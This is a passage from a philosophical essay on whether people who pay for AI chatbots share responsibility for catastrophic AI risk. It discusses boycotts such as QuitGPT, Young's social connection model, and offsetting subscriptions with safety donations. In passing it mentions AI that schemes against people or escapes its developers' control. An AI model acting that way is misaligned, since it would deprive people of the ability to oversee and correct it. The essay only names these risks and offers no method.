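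Hubinger's figure is close to the one from the 2022 survey, so the evidence changed less than who was speaking and how many people heard. But we should be careful not to overestimate how many people are now informed. Even if every view of Coxon's post had come from a different ChatGPT user, more than nine in ten of ChatGPT's weekly users would have missed it. News reports reached some of the others, but a user who doesn't read English or follow the news could still have heard nothing, through no fault of her own.

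The teacher has read about the danger, so she can't plead ignorance of it. But neither she nor anyone else knows whether her fee makes it any greater. Losing the excuse of ignorance doesn't make her guilty, because she needs an excuse only if continuing to pay is wrong, and that depends on the arguments about harm and complicity.

### Bengio's call to the people who build AI

On 8 October Bengio appealed directly to engineers in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), addressing the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He admitted that he had long played down the danger himself because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm.

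His argument is mainly about what safety researchers achieve inside these companies. He thinks their work isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the claims that the United States must beat China and that each company must beat its rivals, because he thinks none of them is ready to build such systems safely. He also doubts that governments will regulate them in time. He wants people who leave these companies to join organisations such as LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that won't scheme against people. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work.

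Bengio doesn't condemn those who stay, and he grants that they have information and resources that outsiders lack, which seems an important concession. Several researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before Coxon, and Nolan suggests that the difference this time was that people still working at Anthropic publicly agreed. Hubinger and Marks might have had less influence if they had already left. So Bengio's case is strongest for an engineer whose work mostly helps the company ship its next model, and weaker for one whose objections other people might act on.

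A call for users to leave would need a different argument. An engineer who leaves can use his scarce skills elsewhere. Joe Benton, for example, left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, as he explains in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). METR and LawZero gain nothing when the teacher cancels her subscription. Bengio is also answering the excuse that a careful person can do more good inside the company, which doesn't apply to the teacher because she isn't paying for her chatbot to make it safer.

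Someone calling on subscribers to cancel would have to argue either that enough of them would do so to change what a developer does, or that paying is wrong even if it changes nothing. In one respect, cancelling is easier to ask for than resigning, because an engineer who resigns may have to give up a career, while a teacher who cancels gives up only some convenience.

### Responsibility without blame

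The American political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought blame was often the wrong thing to look for in cases like the teacher's. Her example in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) is a shopper who buys clothes made in a sweatshop. Under what Young calls the liability model, we look for particular people who caused a harm voluntarily and knowingly. This model suits a factory manager who has workers beaten, but not the shopper, because nobody can trace a particular worker's suffering to her purchase.

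Young doesn't conclude that the shopper has nothing to do with it. On her social connection model, everyone who contributes to the processes that produce an injustice shares a responsibility to help change them. Five features distinguish this model from the liability model:

- finding one person guilty doesn't clear the others;
- practices that everyone regards as normal are open to criticism;
- the main concern is what people should do next;
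- each person is partly responsible, but nobody can measure the exact part;
- people can meet the responsibility only by acting together.

Clothing factory owners told campaigners that they couldn't pay more because competitors would undercut them. Benton thinks competition similarly pushes every frontier AI company to spend too little on safety. In both industries, replacing one bad employer or executive may not change much.

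Young's account also fits less well because it concerns structural injustice, which puts large groups of people under threat of domination or deprivation while others benefit. Human extinction would kill the people who profit from AI along with everyone else. But in the meantime, people who bear the same risk benefit very unequally. A farmer who never uses AI faces the same chance of extinction as an early investor who has made a fortune from it.

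Young's essay leaves open how much each person should do. She later proposed four criteria for deciding this, which Gunnemyr lists in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*. They are power (a person's influence over the process), privilege (what they gain from it), interest (their stake in changing it) and collective ability (how easily they can join with others to change it).

The engineer has the most power, and his salary and perhaps his shares give him a good deal of privilege. He also has the greatest collective ability, because he can talk to his colleagues at work, and the July letter shows that such people can organise. The manager has some power through her contract and could work with other large customers. The investor gains if the shares rise, but so many people own a few shares that they would find it hard to act together. The teacher has little power and gains only a useful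 tool. Her collective ability may be greater than it looks, because she could ask her school or union to demand safety tests before the school buys any AI product.

The four have about the same interest in preventing extinction, since all of them would die in it. Sweatshop workers have the strongest interest in change, and Young thinks they share responsibility for achieving it even though they are the victims. The teacher is both a contributor and a possible victim, so she has two reasons to act.

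Gunnemyr objects that taking part in a process is neither necessary nor sufficient for political responsibility. In the case of AI, the legislator who has never used a chatbot still ought to act, while the beekeeper who uses one may have no special duty to. I think this is a serious problem for Young's account of who is responsible, but less of one for her four measures, which are still a sensible guide to how much someone should do.

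Young also seems too quick to dismiss what a person can do alone. She is right that one shopper won't change conditions in the factories, but one purchase can still make an expected difference, as the argument about chickens showed.

### What 272 experts thought

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts a similar question about who should deal with the dangers of AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their answers. The 272 experts came from 37 countries and took part in up to three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 risks, including cyberattacks and AI that pursues its own goals, but each expert rated only the ones they knew about.

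The experts rated responsibility from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Developers of general-purpose AI had a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, and so did governments, regulators and standards bodies. People affected by AI, whether or not they use it, mostly got 2 or 3. Saeri and colleagues are less consistent about users, describing their responsibility as moderate at most in the results but as moderate to high for many risks in the discussion. The experts also agreed less about who was moderately responsible than about who was primarily responsible. They were clearer that users are among the people most vulnerable to AI risks.

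These ratings are weaker evidence about the teacher than they seem. The user category covers any person or organisation that relies on AI without modifying it much, so it includes banks and armies. "Responsibility" here also combines how far someone should lead efforts to deal with a risk, how able they are to do so, and how far they contribute to the harm. A low rating might mean that users have no duty, or only that they can't do much.

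The experts' reasons are also mostly about how people use AI, not what they pay for. One expert argued that users should be more responsible for AI discrimination than the developers of general-purpose models, because knife makers held responsible for stabbings would end up making only blunt knives. That may be a good argument about people who misuse a tool, but the teacher's worksheets hurt nobody. Her case is more like buying a kitchen knife from a firm that spends the profits on developing explosives.

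### Does blaming users protect the companies?

Some people will object that asking whether users are responsible helps the companies avoid scrutiny. Campaigners have made the same complaint about the personal carbon footprint, which the oil company BP promoted in its advertising in the 2000s. They argue that while people worried about their own driving, they weren't asking what BP was doing. Saeri and colleagues warn of an "accountability sink", in which so many people share responsibility that nobody takes it. One of their experts wrote that individuals are responsible for sharing misinformation on social media, but that the platforms should concern us more.

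The objection seems to assume that there is a fixed amount of responsibility, so that assigning some to users leaves less for the companies. Michael Zimmerman argued against this assumption in "Sharing Responsibility" (1985). Suppose two people, acting separately, each put a full lethal dose of poison in a man's tea. Each is as responsible for his death as if the other had done nothing, since dividing the responsibility would let a murderer halve his guilt by finding an accomplice.

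The case is less clear if each poisoner puts in half a dose, since neither supplied all the poison that killed the man. But each is then less responsible because he did less, not because someone else is also to blame. His responsibility would be the same if the other half had leaked from a rusty tin. Similarly, Anthropic's responsibility for how it builds its models depends on what Anthropic does, and the teacher can't reduce it by accepting some responsibility herself.

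Some things do come in fixed amounts. If a court orders $1 million in compensation, the more one defendant pays, the less the others have to. Public attention is limited too, and time spent arguing about whether teachers should cancel their subscriptions can't be spent on how to regulate developers. So the objection is a good reason for campaigners to concentrate on companies and governments, even though it doesn't show that users have no responsibility.

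How campaigners speak to users also matters. Young noticed that people who feel accused tend to look for someone else to blame, which is easy when so many others are involved. The teacher could point to the engineer, who could point to his managers, who could point to their competitors. She may respond better if campaigners ask her to write to her representative in support of stricter rules for developers. Her letter would add to the pressure on the companies instead of drawing attention away from them.

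## The consumer boycotts of 2026

The teacher's excuse for keeping her subscription is that cancelling would change nothing. One reply is that she should cancel together with other people. In February 2026, a campaign called QuitGPT began asking ChatGPT users to do that, and its organisers eventually claimed 4 million participants. But the risk of catastrophe wasn't their main complaint, and by the autumn ChatGPT had far more users than when the campaign began.

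### From a political donation to a Pentagon deal

In September 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports Donald Trump. Everything-PR, a public relations trade site, reports that theirs was the largest gift in the fund's filing for the second half of the year. OpenAI says its executives' donations are personal and that the company has given nothing to such funds. The gift became public in January 2026 and prompted many of the boycott organisers to act. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reports that others objected to US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) screening job applicants' résumés with a tool that ran on an OpenAI model.

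The QuitGPT campaign began in early February. Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* describes it as decentralised, spreading through Reddit, Instagram and websites where people pledged to drop their paid plans. Around the same time, the podcaster and marketing professor Scott Galloway, angry about Trump's immigration policies, launched Resist and Unsubscribe, which asked people to cancel subscriptions or delete apps from technology and AI companies. He called it "a temporary, coordinated pullback from consumer discretionary spending" (Fortune, 2026).

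QuitGPT grew much faster after 27 February. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, at the risk of losing a $200 million contract. Their talks broke down, and within hours OpenAI announced an agreement to put its own models on classified military networks. *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (Farrant, 2026) reports that the campaign accused OpenAI of agreeing to "killer robots and mass surveillance". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the Pentagon had shown a deep respect for safety.

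The organisers counted 17,000 pledges in the campaign's first weeks. Their figure rose to 700,000 by mid-February, 1.5 million at the start of March, over 2.5 million soon afterwards, and later 4 million. All these figures come from the organisers, and TechRadar noted that even the first was hard to verify. They also don't all measure the same thing. The 17,000 had signed a pledge saying that they had cancelled their subscriptions or would do so. The 1.5 million included anyone who had cancelled, shared a boycott message on social media or signed up on the campaign's website, so people who had never paid for ChatGPT and still used it could be counted.

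Futurism quotes a passage from the campaign's website that complained about Trump, ICE and people becoming dependent on chatbots. The website also mentioned employees who had left OpenAI because of its leaders' "recklessness", the complaint closest to the worries of people like Coxon. Alfred Stephen, a freelance software developer, said that Brockman's donation finally made him cancel. After February, QuitGPT also warned about lethal AI, but it meant weapons that an army chooses to use, rather than systems that escape everyone's control.

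The organisers picked ChatGPT partly because they thought it was vulnerable to a boycott. QuitGPT pointed out that ChatGPT was losing market share, OpenAI was losing money, and many users didn't know about the alternatives. Making an example of one company would warn the others. The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman compared the campaign to the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955, which targeted one city's bus company rather than segregation across the United States.

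### Did it hurt OpenAI?

Some people clearly left ChatGPT. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, reached the top of Apple's App Store at the end of February. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that on 28 February Americans uninstalled ChatGPT's app at nearly four times the previous day's rate. But people uninstall popular apps every day, so the multiple means little without the usual number. Someone can also delete the app but forget to cancel a paid subscription.

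The protest may also have won a concession. In early March Altman said that OpenAI would amend its agreement to rule out intentional surveillance of Americans, and admitted that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Some OpenAI employees had also objected, so it's hard to know how much customers influenced the decision.

ChatGPT grew from just over 900 million weekly users in late February to 1.2 billion by late September, an average gain of about 1.4 million a day. Even if all 4 million participants had been weekly users who left for good, growth at that rate would have replaced them in about three days.

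The growth in users doesn't show that the boycott failed. Even if every participant had left and persuaded four friends not to use ChatGPT, the boycott would have reduced the total only from 1.22 billion to 1.2 billion, and OpenAI would probably have announced 1.2 billion either way. To know what the campaign did, we would have to know what would have happened without it, and a total that was already rising quickly is a poor guide to that.

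Economists had the same difficulty separating a boycott's effect from an existing trend, this time a downward one, when Americans boycotted French wine in 2003 because France opposed the invasion of Iraq. News reports said that sales had plunged. In "French Wine and the U.S. Boycott of 2003" (2007), Orley Ashenfelter, Stephen Ciccarella and Howard Shatz found no effect after accounting for the usual drop after the holidays and French wine's long decline in the American market. In "Consumer Boycotts" (2009), Larry Chavis and Phillip Leslie estimated that the boycott cut sales by 26% at its peak and by 13% over six months. Since economists disagreed this much even with detailed sales records, a user count alone is not enough to determine the effect of QuitGPT.

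A better test would compare people who were likely to join with people who weren't:

effect = (change among likely boycotters) − (change among everyone else).

For example, if monthly cancellations rose from 5% to 8% in places that vote heavily against Trump and from 5% to 6% elsewhere, the boycott would account for roughly two percentage points of the increase in the first group. Card companies have the records for such a comparison. It would still assume that nothing else affected the two groups differently, and that Trump's supporters didn't respond to the boycott by subscribing to ChatGPT. Opponents of a boycott can raise sales. Jura Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu found that Goya Foods' sales rose by 22% after its head praised Trump in 2020, despite calls for a boycott, and were back to normal within three weeks.

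Claude's rise is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Anthropic had advertised during the Super Bowl earlier in February, and Transformer's *The two fronts in the OpenAI and Anthropic battle* dates the success of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to the end of 2025. Some of the people who downloaded Claude in March would have done so anyway.

Even if all 4 million participants had cancelled a $20-a-month plan, OpenAI would have lost $960 million a year, or about 2% of its annualised revenue at the end of November. If one in ten had cancelled, it would have lost about 0.2%. OpenAI was spending more than twice its revenue, so it might have noticed the larger loss but probably not the smaller one.

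Boycotts may not usually work by reducing sales, however. In "A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism" (2008), the sociologist Brayden King studied boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005. Most companies conceded nothing. Boycotts were more likely to win concessions if they attracted a lot of press coverage, and if the company's sales or reputation was already suffering. QuitGPT attracted a lot of coverage, and OpenAI's reputation was suffering in the week of the Pentagon deal. King's findings are consistent with OpenAI changing the wording of a contract while its user numbers kept rising. They give less reason to expect that a boycott could make OpenAI give up its most valuable plans.

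### Leaving one frontier developer for another

The campaign recommended Claude and Google's Gemini, along with smaller services that promise more privacy, such as Confer, Alpine and Lumo. Any of these might suit someone protesting against a donation to Trump, but the choice between them matters a great deal for someone worried about catastrophe.

As with the teacher's own subscription, switching lowers the risk only if a dollar spent at the new company adds less danger than a dollar spent at the old one. If a dollar adds 10% more danger at Anthropic than at OpenAI, switching from OpenAI to Anthropic slightly increases the risk.

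A boycott that moves money between close competitors may make AI development more dangerous. "Racing to the Precipice" (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race to build powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety, and more safety slows it down. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. If the leader has a skill of 10 and its rival has 7 and takes no precautions, the leader can choose a safety level of almost 3 and still win. If a boycott of the leader raises the rival's skill to 9, the leader has to keep its safety level below 1 to win. In this model, a boycott makes the race more dangerous if it targets the leader and safer if it targets the company behind.

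The model leaves out most of what distinguishes one company from another, and revenue isn't the same as skill. Switching can also reward good behaviour. People who moved to Claude in March rewarded Anthropic for turning down a powerful customer, and other companies may have noticed. But Anthropic had turned down certain military uses of its models, not the development of more powerful ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about extinction, runs a campaign website called *Do not accept* that lists Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause development if it couldn't do it safely. Time magazine reported on 24 February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped the promise. Three days later, ChatGPT users began moving to Claude in large numbers.

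The smaller services partly avoid this problem. Lumo, for example, runs models that other organisations have released for anyone to use, so a subscription to it doesn't directly fund the next frontier model. The teacher might find that it writes a worksheet nearly as well.

### Boycotting because of the danger

Marcus published his call for a boycott on 9 September, the day of Hubinger's post about extinction. Unlike QuitGPT, he objected to the whole industry, and his reason was the danger. He argued that the developers were, by their own admission, doing something irreversible and extremely dangerous without the public's consent or a serious plan. He had testified to the US Senate more than three years earlier and come away optimistic, but nothing substantial had reached a vote. He now regarded a boycott as a last resort that might be necessary.

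He wants developers to pause building, or at least deploying, what he calls "incorrigible AI" (AI that we can't trust or align with human values) until there are better technical and political answers. On the technical side, he wants systems that follow instructions reliably and consistently. He says developers should either make language models reliable or start again with deterministic systems, which always give the same output for the same input. His examples are search engines and route planners, which have never broken out of a test environment.

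Determinism probably wouldn't help as much as Marcus suggests. Engineers can already make a language model always pick its most probable next word, and it will then make the same mistake every time. Predictable errors are easier to study, but a system that reliably did the wrong thing wouldn't be safe. Marcus also doesn't say how reliable a model would have to be, or who would judge. A boycott needs a demand that the company can recognise and meet, such as "amend this contract". If the demand is to "get their house in order", boycotters won't know when to resubscribe.

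Marcus answers the objection that China would carry on regardless by saying that it is time to make a deal with China. He quotes the journalist Derek Thompson, who says that companies relying on this excuse ought to be extremely sure that China would build the technology anyway. That is a fair demand of people who believe they are building something dangerous. But only governments can make a deal with China, and Marcus has lost faith in the American government. The boycott would therefore have to work indirectly, by convincing politicians or the companies that they need an agreement.

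Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) make a different criticism in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*. They argue that the term "AI" does not refer to one coherent thing, and that people who protest against it as if it were a single agent reinforce the companies' hype and power. Marcus partly avoids this problem, since he names the kind of system he objects to and exempts search engines. But a boycott of all generative AI would also hurt a small firm with a translation tool that nobody considers a catastrophic risk. A boycott limited to frontier developers would put more pressure on the companies creating the risk.

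MIRI's campaign, launched in November with the agency Don't Panic, collects names rather than cancellations. Its website imitates the terms and conditions that people accept without reading. One term is "You accept that this will very likely kill everyone". Another is that we can't stop because someone else might build it first. *Do not accept* gives the same answer to this as Marcus gives about China, but adds a precedent from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union were bitter rivals, but they recognised that neither could win a nuclear war and negotiated limits on the spread of nuclear weapons.

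Some people who share MIRI's concerns doubt that the campaign will persuade anyone new. On the forum LessWrong, rcc (2026) complained in *rcc's Shortform* that the film never defines superintelligence and gives no reason to think it would kill people. Most viewers already agree that extinction would be bad. Others replied that an emotional appeal can come first and the arguments later, and that any advertising is better than none, because silence suggests few people care.

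A signature doesn't reduce anyone's revenue, so on the expected-value account it matters only if politicians, companies or other citizens respond to it. But it doesn't send money to a rival developer either, and people who need a chatbot to do their jobs can also sign.

### Boycotters who can't win, and customers who don't want them to

In June, before Marcus made his call, the open-source programmer and ecologist Alice Cecile (2026) argued in *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough* that such efforts can't succeed. She thinks AI is doing terrible harm through surveillance, lost jobs, propaganda and carbon emissions, though she is much less sympathetic to warnings about extinction. She also thinks people can't uninvent AI or boycott it out of existence, and can barely regulate it in any way that matters. In her view, they must adapt to it, without necessarily adopting it, and aim for something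 more ambitious than refusal.

Cecile grants that boycotts "might help" but says they won't work. If the aim is to make AI disappear, she is surely right, because the methods are public and a company that lost every consumer could still sell to businesses and governments. But a boycott could be well worth joining without ending AI if it delayed the most dangerous models by six months or persuaded developers to accept independent tests. Tech Policy Press is more hopeful, arguing that AI's spread isn't inevitable if enough people refuse to take part. It agrees, though, that this would mean mobilising workers, unions and community groups as well as individual consumers.

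Other customers want the opposite of what Marcus wants. On 18 September, nine days after he published his call, chatbot subscribers sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the competing companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption to work on safety.

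If carmakers agreed not to improve their engines, their customers would pay for worse cars, and competition law exists partly to stop that. The complaint therefore isn't absurd, though it is much less clear that statements in favour of slowing down amount to an agreement. But the lawsuit makes it hard to treat "the users" as a group with one purpose, because the teacher and the people who sued pay for the same kind of product, and some of these users want the next model sooner.

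In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects peaceful political boycotts. Customers can therefore legally agree with one another to stop buying a product, but competing companies may not be free to agree to stop building it. Even if a boycott convinced every AI developer that it should slow down, each might still refuse to go first and be afraid to make an agreement with the others. A law requiring all of them to slow down would remove both obstacles.

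### Helping without making a difference

Suppose the teacher is considering Marcus's boycott but thinks it will probably fail. Nefsky offers her a reason to join that doesn't depend on whether her own cancellation decides the outcome.

Parfit has an example in which wounded men lie thirsty in a desert, and a large number of people each have a pint of water. They can pour their pints into a cart, which will carry the water to the men to share equally. Each pint gives each man perhaps one more drop, too little for him to notice. Yet it seems obvious that anyone with a pint has a reason to pour it in. In "How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference" (2017), Nefsky explains this by separating two things that people usually run together. An act can help to bring about an outcome even if the outcome doesn't depend on it. Roughly, she sets two conditions:

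- the act could be part of what brings the outcome about;
- when the person acts, it is still possible that the outcome won't come about, at least partly because too few people act in this way.

The second condition rules out pointless contributions. If the cart already holds all the water the men can drink, another pint doesn't help. Both conditions seem to hold for the boycott. Developers might slow down under pressure from customers, and if they don't, one reason could be that too few customers left. So the teacher's cancellation could help, even if the result would be the same without her.

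Andrea Asker argues in "The Problem of Collective Impact: Why Helping Doesn't Do the Trick" (2023) that Nefsky's account doesn't solve the problem. An example shows why someone might agree. Suppose it takes 10 million cancellations to bring about a pause, and the teacher knows that either 4 million or 15 million other people will cancel. Both of Nefsky's conditions hold. If 15 million cancel, the teacher can be part of what brought about the pause, and if 4 million do, the boycott fails for lack of people. But her cancelling makes nobody safer in either case. Nefsky could reply that the teacher helps if the boycott succeeds, much as a voter helps to elect a candidate who wins easily. People do talk that way, but it's hard to see why helping in this sense should matter to someone whose aim is to prevent a disaster.

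Gunnemyr, who criticised Young's social connection model, has proposed an alternative with Caroline Touborg in "Reasons for Action: Making a Difference to the Security of Outcomes" (2022). They suggest that a person has a reason to do what makes a good outcome more secure, even if it would have happened anyway. With 15 million boycotters, 5 million could drop out before the pause was lost, and the teacher's cancellation raises that margin by one. If only 4 million cancel, she brings success one person closer. Her cancellation has an effect in both cases, but if she is certain that the total will be far from 10 million, it still won't affect whether there is a pause.

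In practice the teacher doesn't know how many people will join, so the helping and expected-value accounts will usually support the same choice. The main weakness of the helping account is that it can explain why joining isn't pointless, but not how strong her reason to join is. To decide whether to give up a useful tool, she needs some idea of how likely the boycott is to work and how much it would achieve.

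### Keeping out of it

In "Participation and Superfluity" (2020), Jan Willem Wieland and Rutger van Oeveren argue that someone may also have a reason to boycott a product in order to avoid taking part in a harm, even if boycotting does nothing to reduce it. The title refers to an objection from Nefsky, who asks why we should say that a person takes part in the harm at all if her act is superfluous.

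Nefsky still thinks, as she does about complicity accounts in general, that an act counts as doing one's part only if it has some chance of helping or hurting. Wieland and van Oeveren could point to the sixth person who helps push Sinnott-Armstrong's car over the cliff. But that person does push the car, so he makes a contribution, even though it is unnecessary.

A payment to a developer is more like the man's push than like an empty gesture, because the money goes into the fund that pays for the next model. So the participation account can apply to the teacher. It also has the advantage that it doesn't depend on the boycott succeeding, since she would have stopped paying even if nobody else cancelled.

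That independence has drawbacks. If the account requires the teacher to stay out of the development of dangerous AI, moving to Claude or Gemini doesn't satisfy it, and many of the people who left ChatGPT in March haven't satisfied it either. The account also gives her no reason to prefer a well-run boycott to a hopeless one. The reason it does give her for staying out is weak, like her complicity.

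### Organising before cancelling

Baylor Johnson argues in "Ethical Obligations in a Tragedy of the Commons" (2003) that in cases like these a person's main duty is to work for an agreement that binds everyone, and then keep to it, rather than to cut back alone. If one herder takes cattle off an overgrazed common, the other herders' cattle may eat the grass instead. Stephanie Collins makes a related claim about groups that aren't yet organised. A crowd on a beach can't have a duty to carry out a rescue that needs coordination, but each person in it can have a duty to take steps towards forming a group that could.

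The Montgomery boycott supports this more than it supports quitting alone. Black residents had been about three quarters of the bus company's passengers, and they stayed off the buses for more than a year. They could keep it up because volunteers ran a car pool of about 300 vehicles to get people to work. The city gave way only when the Supreme Court ruled against segregated buses, in a case the boycott's supporters had brought during the boycott. QuitGPT's 4 million would have been less than half a percent of ChatGPT's users. It had a website and a demonstration outside OpenAI's headquarters, but apart from a list of other chatbots, it had nothing like the car pool to help people stay away once they missed the product.

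A boycott can be unlikely to succeed for two different reasons, and the accounts give different advice about each. The first is that developers would probably hold out even if plenty of people joined. Suppose that 10 million boycotters would have one chance in a thousand of winning a year's pause, and that each of them adds an equal part of that chance. Suppose also, as in the earlier example, that the extra year lowers the probability of extinction by one percentage point, which is worth 80 million expected lives. The teacher's cancellation then adds one chance in 10 billion of saving 80 million lives, or 0.008 of a life. At $13 million a life, that is worth about $100,000. If a year without a chatbot costs her $500, joining would be worthwhile even if the boycott's chance of success were only about one in 200,000. So a boycott's probable failure isn't a good enough reason to stay out of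 it.

The boycott may also attract far too few people. If the teacher has good evidence that it needs 10 million people and will get 50,000, her own cancellation adds almost nothing, however much a pause would be worth. She is then like Richard's customers, who know that his sales won't come near the threshold. Nefsky's account gives her little more reason to cancel, because if nobody expects the boycott to reach the size it needs, her cancellation has no realistic prospect of being part of a success. She still has the weak reason that comes from participation.

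The duty to organise fits this second situation best because it directly addresses the shortage of people. Organisers could ask for conditional pledges, like those on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, which charges backers only if a project reaches its target. People would promise to cancel on a given day if 10 million others had promised too. Nobody would have to give up a useful tool unless enough others did the same, and the developers would lose all those customers at once. The teacher could also ask her union to recommend the pledge. If 100 colleagues read her message and five of them sign, she has done five times as much as by signing alone.

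A user may do more by asking for a law than by joining a boycott, because a law doesn't depend on keeping its supporters together for as long as the danger lasts. The campaign group Ekō is trying to collect a million signatures for *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026), to put to lawmakers, regulators and technology executives. One signature is as unlikely to decide the matter as one cancellation, but a law would also bind developers whose customers never heard of the boycott and developers who sued to stop a slowdown.

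## Paying for AI while donating to make it safer

A worried user can keep her chatbot while donating money, just as she can while signing petitions or organising. Suppose the teacher keeps her $20 subscription because it helps her at work, but also gives $20 a month to a charity that does AI safety research or campaigns for stricter rules. She hopes her donation makes up for her fee.

People have debated paying for AI while donating to make it safer since 2023 on the EA Forum, a website for effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their time and money. Many of them fear AI, but Nick Laing (2026), in *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT*, says they seem "a bit allergic" to boycotts. Matching payments with donations appeals to them more. In *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions*, a user who expected to pay OpenAI $480 over two years gave $240 each to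 MIRI and to GovAI, which researches how to govern AI. The user later admitted in the replies that there was no principled reason to match one to one, and that it was just an obvious figure for people to settle on.

Others on the forum thought subscribers could donate more than their subscriptions cost. If a freelance translator earns an extra $2,000 a year by using a chatbot and gives half of it to safety work, she donates about four dollars for every dollar she pays OpenAI. This argument applies less to the teacher, because her salary stays the same however quickly she writes worksheets.

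One objection is that people should give wherever their money does the most good, which may have nothing to do with AI. A user who matched their AI payments with donations replied that a public pledge shows others that someone cares about the problem and may lead them to act too. In the 2024 discussion *Cancelling GPT subscription*, the original poster called paying OpenAI while fearing AI "unjustifiable". They thought the "naive math" of offsetting might work out, but compared offsetting to eating factory-farmed meat while donating to animal charities.

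### What a carbon offset does

The idea comes from the climate debate. Someone offsets her emissions if, for every tonne of greenhouse gas she causes to be emitted, she causes another tonne to be removed from the atmosphere or kept out of it. In *The Public and Private Morality of Climate Change*, Broome (2012) argues that a person who offsets all her emissions does no harm through climate change. She has nothing to compensate anyone for, because she adds no net greenhouse gas to the atmosphere. Given his later work on the atmosphere's instability, it is safer to say that she does no expected harm.

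Broome also answers people who would rather give to the most effective charity. He estimated that offsetting a rich person's emissions for a year cost a few hundred dollars and lengthened other people's lives by a day or two in total. The same money could cure someone of tuberculosis and give them years or decades more life. But he regards not harming people as a duty of justice, which we owe to the people we would otherwise harm and can't fulfil by helping someone else. If he is right, the teacher may owe something to the people her fee endangers, even if another charity would do more good.

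Broome concedes that people can't easily be sure the emissions cuts they pay for really happen. In "Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?", Raphael Calel and colleagues studied wind farms in India and estimated that at least 52% of the offsets went to projects that companies would very probably have built anyway.

Offsetting a harm may not make it permissible, even when the offset works. In *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, John, Askell and Wilkinson point out that the atmosphere is so unstable that emitting gas in one place and removing it in another still changes which people die. They compare offsetting a flight to burning down a house with a family of six inside and then paying for fire safety measures that save at least as many people elsewhere. Most people would think the arson is still wrong.

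### When reducing one risk makes up for another

Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity (2021), in "Offsetting and Risk Imposition", try to distinguish the flight from the fire. They focus on people's prospects, meaning the harms each person might suffer and how likely each harm is. In a later reply to a critic, "Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?", they imagine a lottery, drawn from a bag, that decides which person will suffer a harm. Someone who shakes the bag before the draw probably changes who suffers, but doesn't make anyone more likely to suffer. They think emitting and offsetting can be like shaking the bag.

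Their main example is a boat trip that releases 100 units of a toxin into a river, enough to cause one expected death from cancer in the town downstream. If the boater also runs a machine that extracts 100 units, the trip seems permissible. Barry and Cullity use variations on this case to argue for several conditions:

- the town must face no more risk than if she had neither gone boating nor run the machine;
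- extraction that she already owed the town, perhaps because it had paid her to do it, doesn't count;
- she gets no credit for stopping someone else from polluting, for example by paying her neighbour Ned to cancel his trip;
- she must protect the people she endangers, so running the machine in a different river doesn't count.

The condition about Ned is the most controversial. In *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?* (2024), Brian Berkey supposes that the river already contains 1,000 units of the toxin. The boater can spend $100 extracting the 100 units she adds, but Ned will add another 100, leaving 1,100. Or she can pay Ned $50 to stay at home and spend another $50 extracting 50 units, leaving 1,050. Barry and Cullity's conditions allow the first plan and forbid the second, although the second is better for the town. Berkey proposes that she should spend at least the cost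 of extracting her own pollution, in whatever way most reduces the town's risk.

John and colleagues object to relying on prospects at all. In their example, a mercenary fires into the air so that the bullets will fall on a crowd of civilians, then throws her bulletproof vest into the crowd. She doesn't know who will pick it up, so it lowers each person's risk by as much as her bullets raised it, yet she still acts terribly. But unlike the teacher, who is trying to write worksheets, the mercenary is trying to kill people. The example therefore shows only that leaving everyone's prospects unchanged doesn't always make an act acceptable.

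### How effective the donation has to be

To apply the first condition to AI, we need a counterpart to risk elasticity. Call it safety elasticity: the percentage by which the probability of catastrophe falls when total spending on AI safety rises by one per cent. The donation cancels the fee's effect if

(donation ÷ safety spending) × safety elasticity = (fee ÷ developer's revenue) × risk elasticity.

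The probability of catastrophe and the number of lives at stake would multiply both the harm from paying for AI and the benefit from donating, so they cancel out. Two people who disagree about whether the risk is 1% or 10% can therefore agree on how much to donate, if they agree about the elasticities, meaning how strongly the risk responds to spending on AI and to safety donations.

Far less money goes to safety than to developers. Coefficient Giving, a large funder, committed $168 million to AI safety and related work in 2024 and has increased its giving since, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Figures in the *AI safety funder bulletin* suggest that another funder, Longview, may direct about $350 million in 2026. If all donors together give $1 billion a year, the teacher's $240 is 50 times as large a share of safety spending as of OpenAI's $50 billion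 in revenue.

If the risk elasticity is 0.01, her matching donation offsets the risk from her fee as long as the safety elasticity is at least 0.01 ÷ 50, or 0.0002. A billion dollars of safety work would then have to lower a 10% probability of catastrophe to 9.9998%. If the risk elasticity were 1, the same money would have to lower it to 9.98%.

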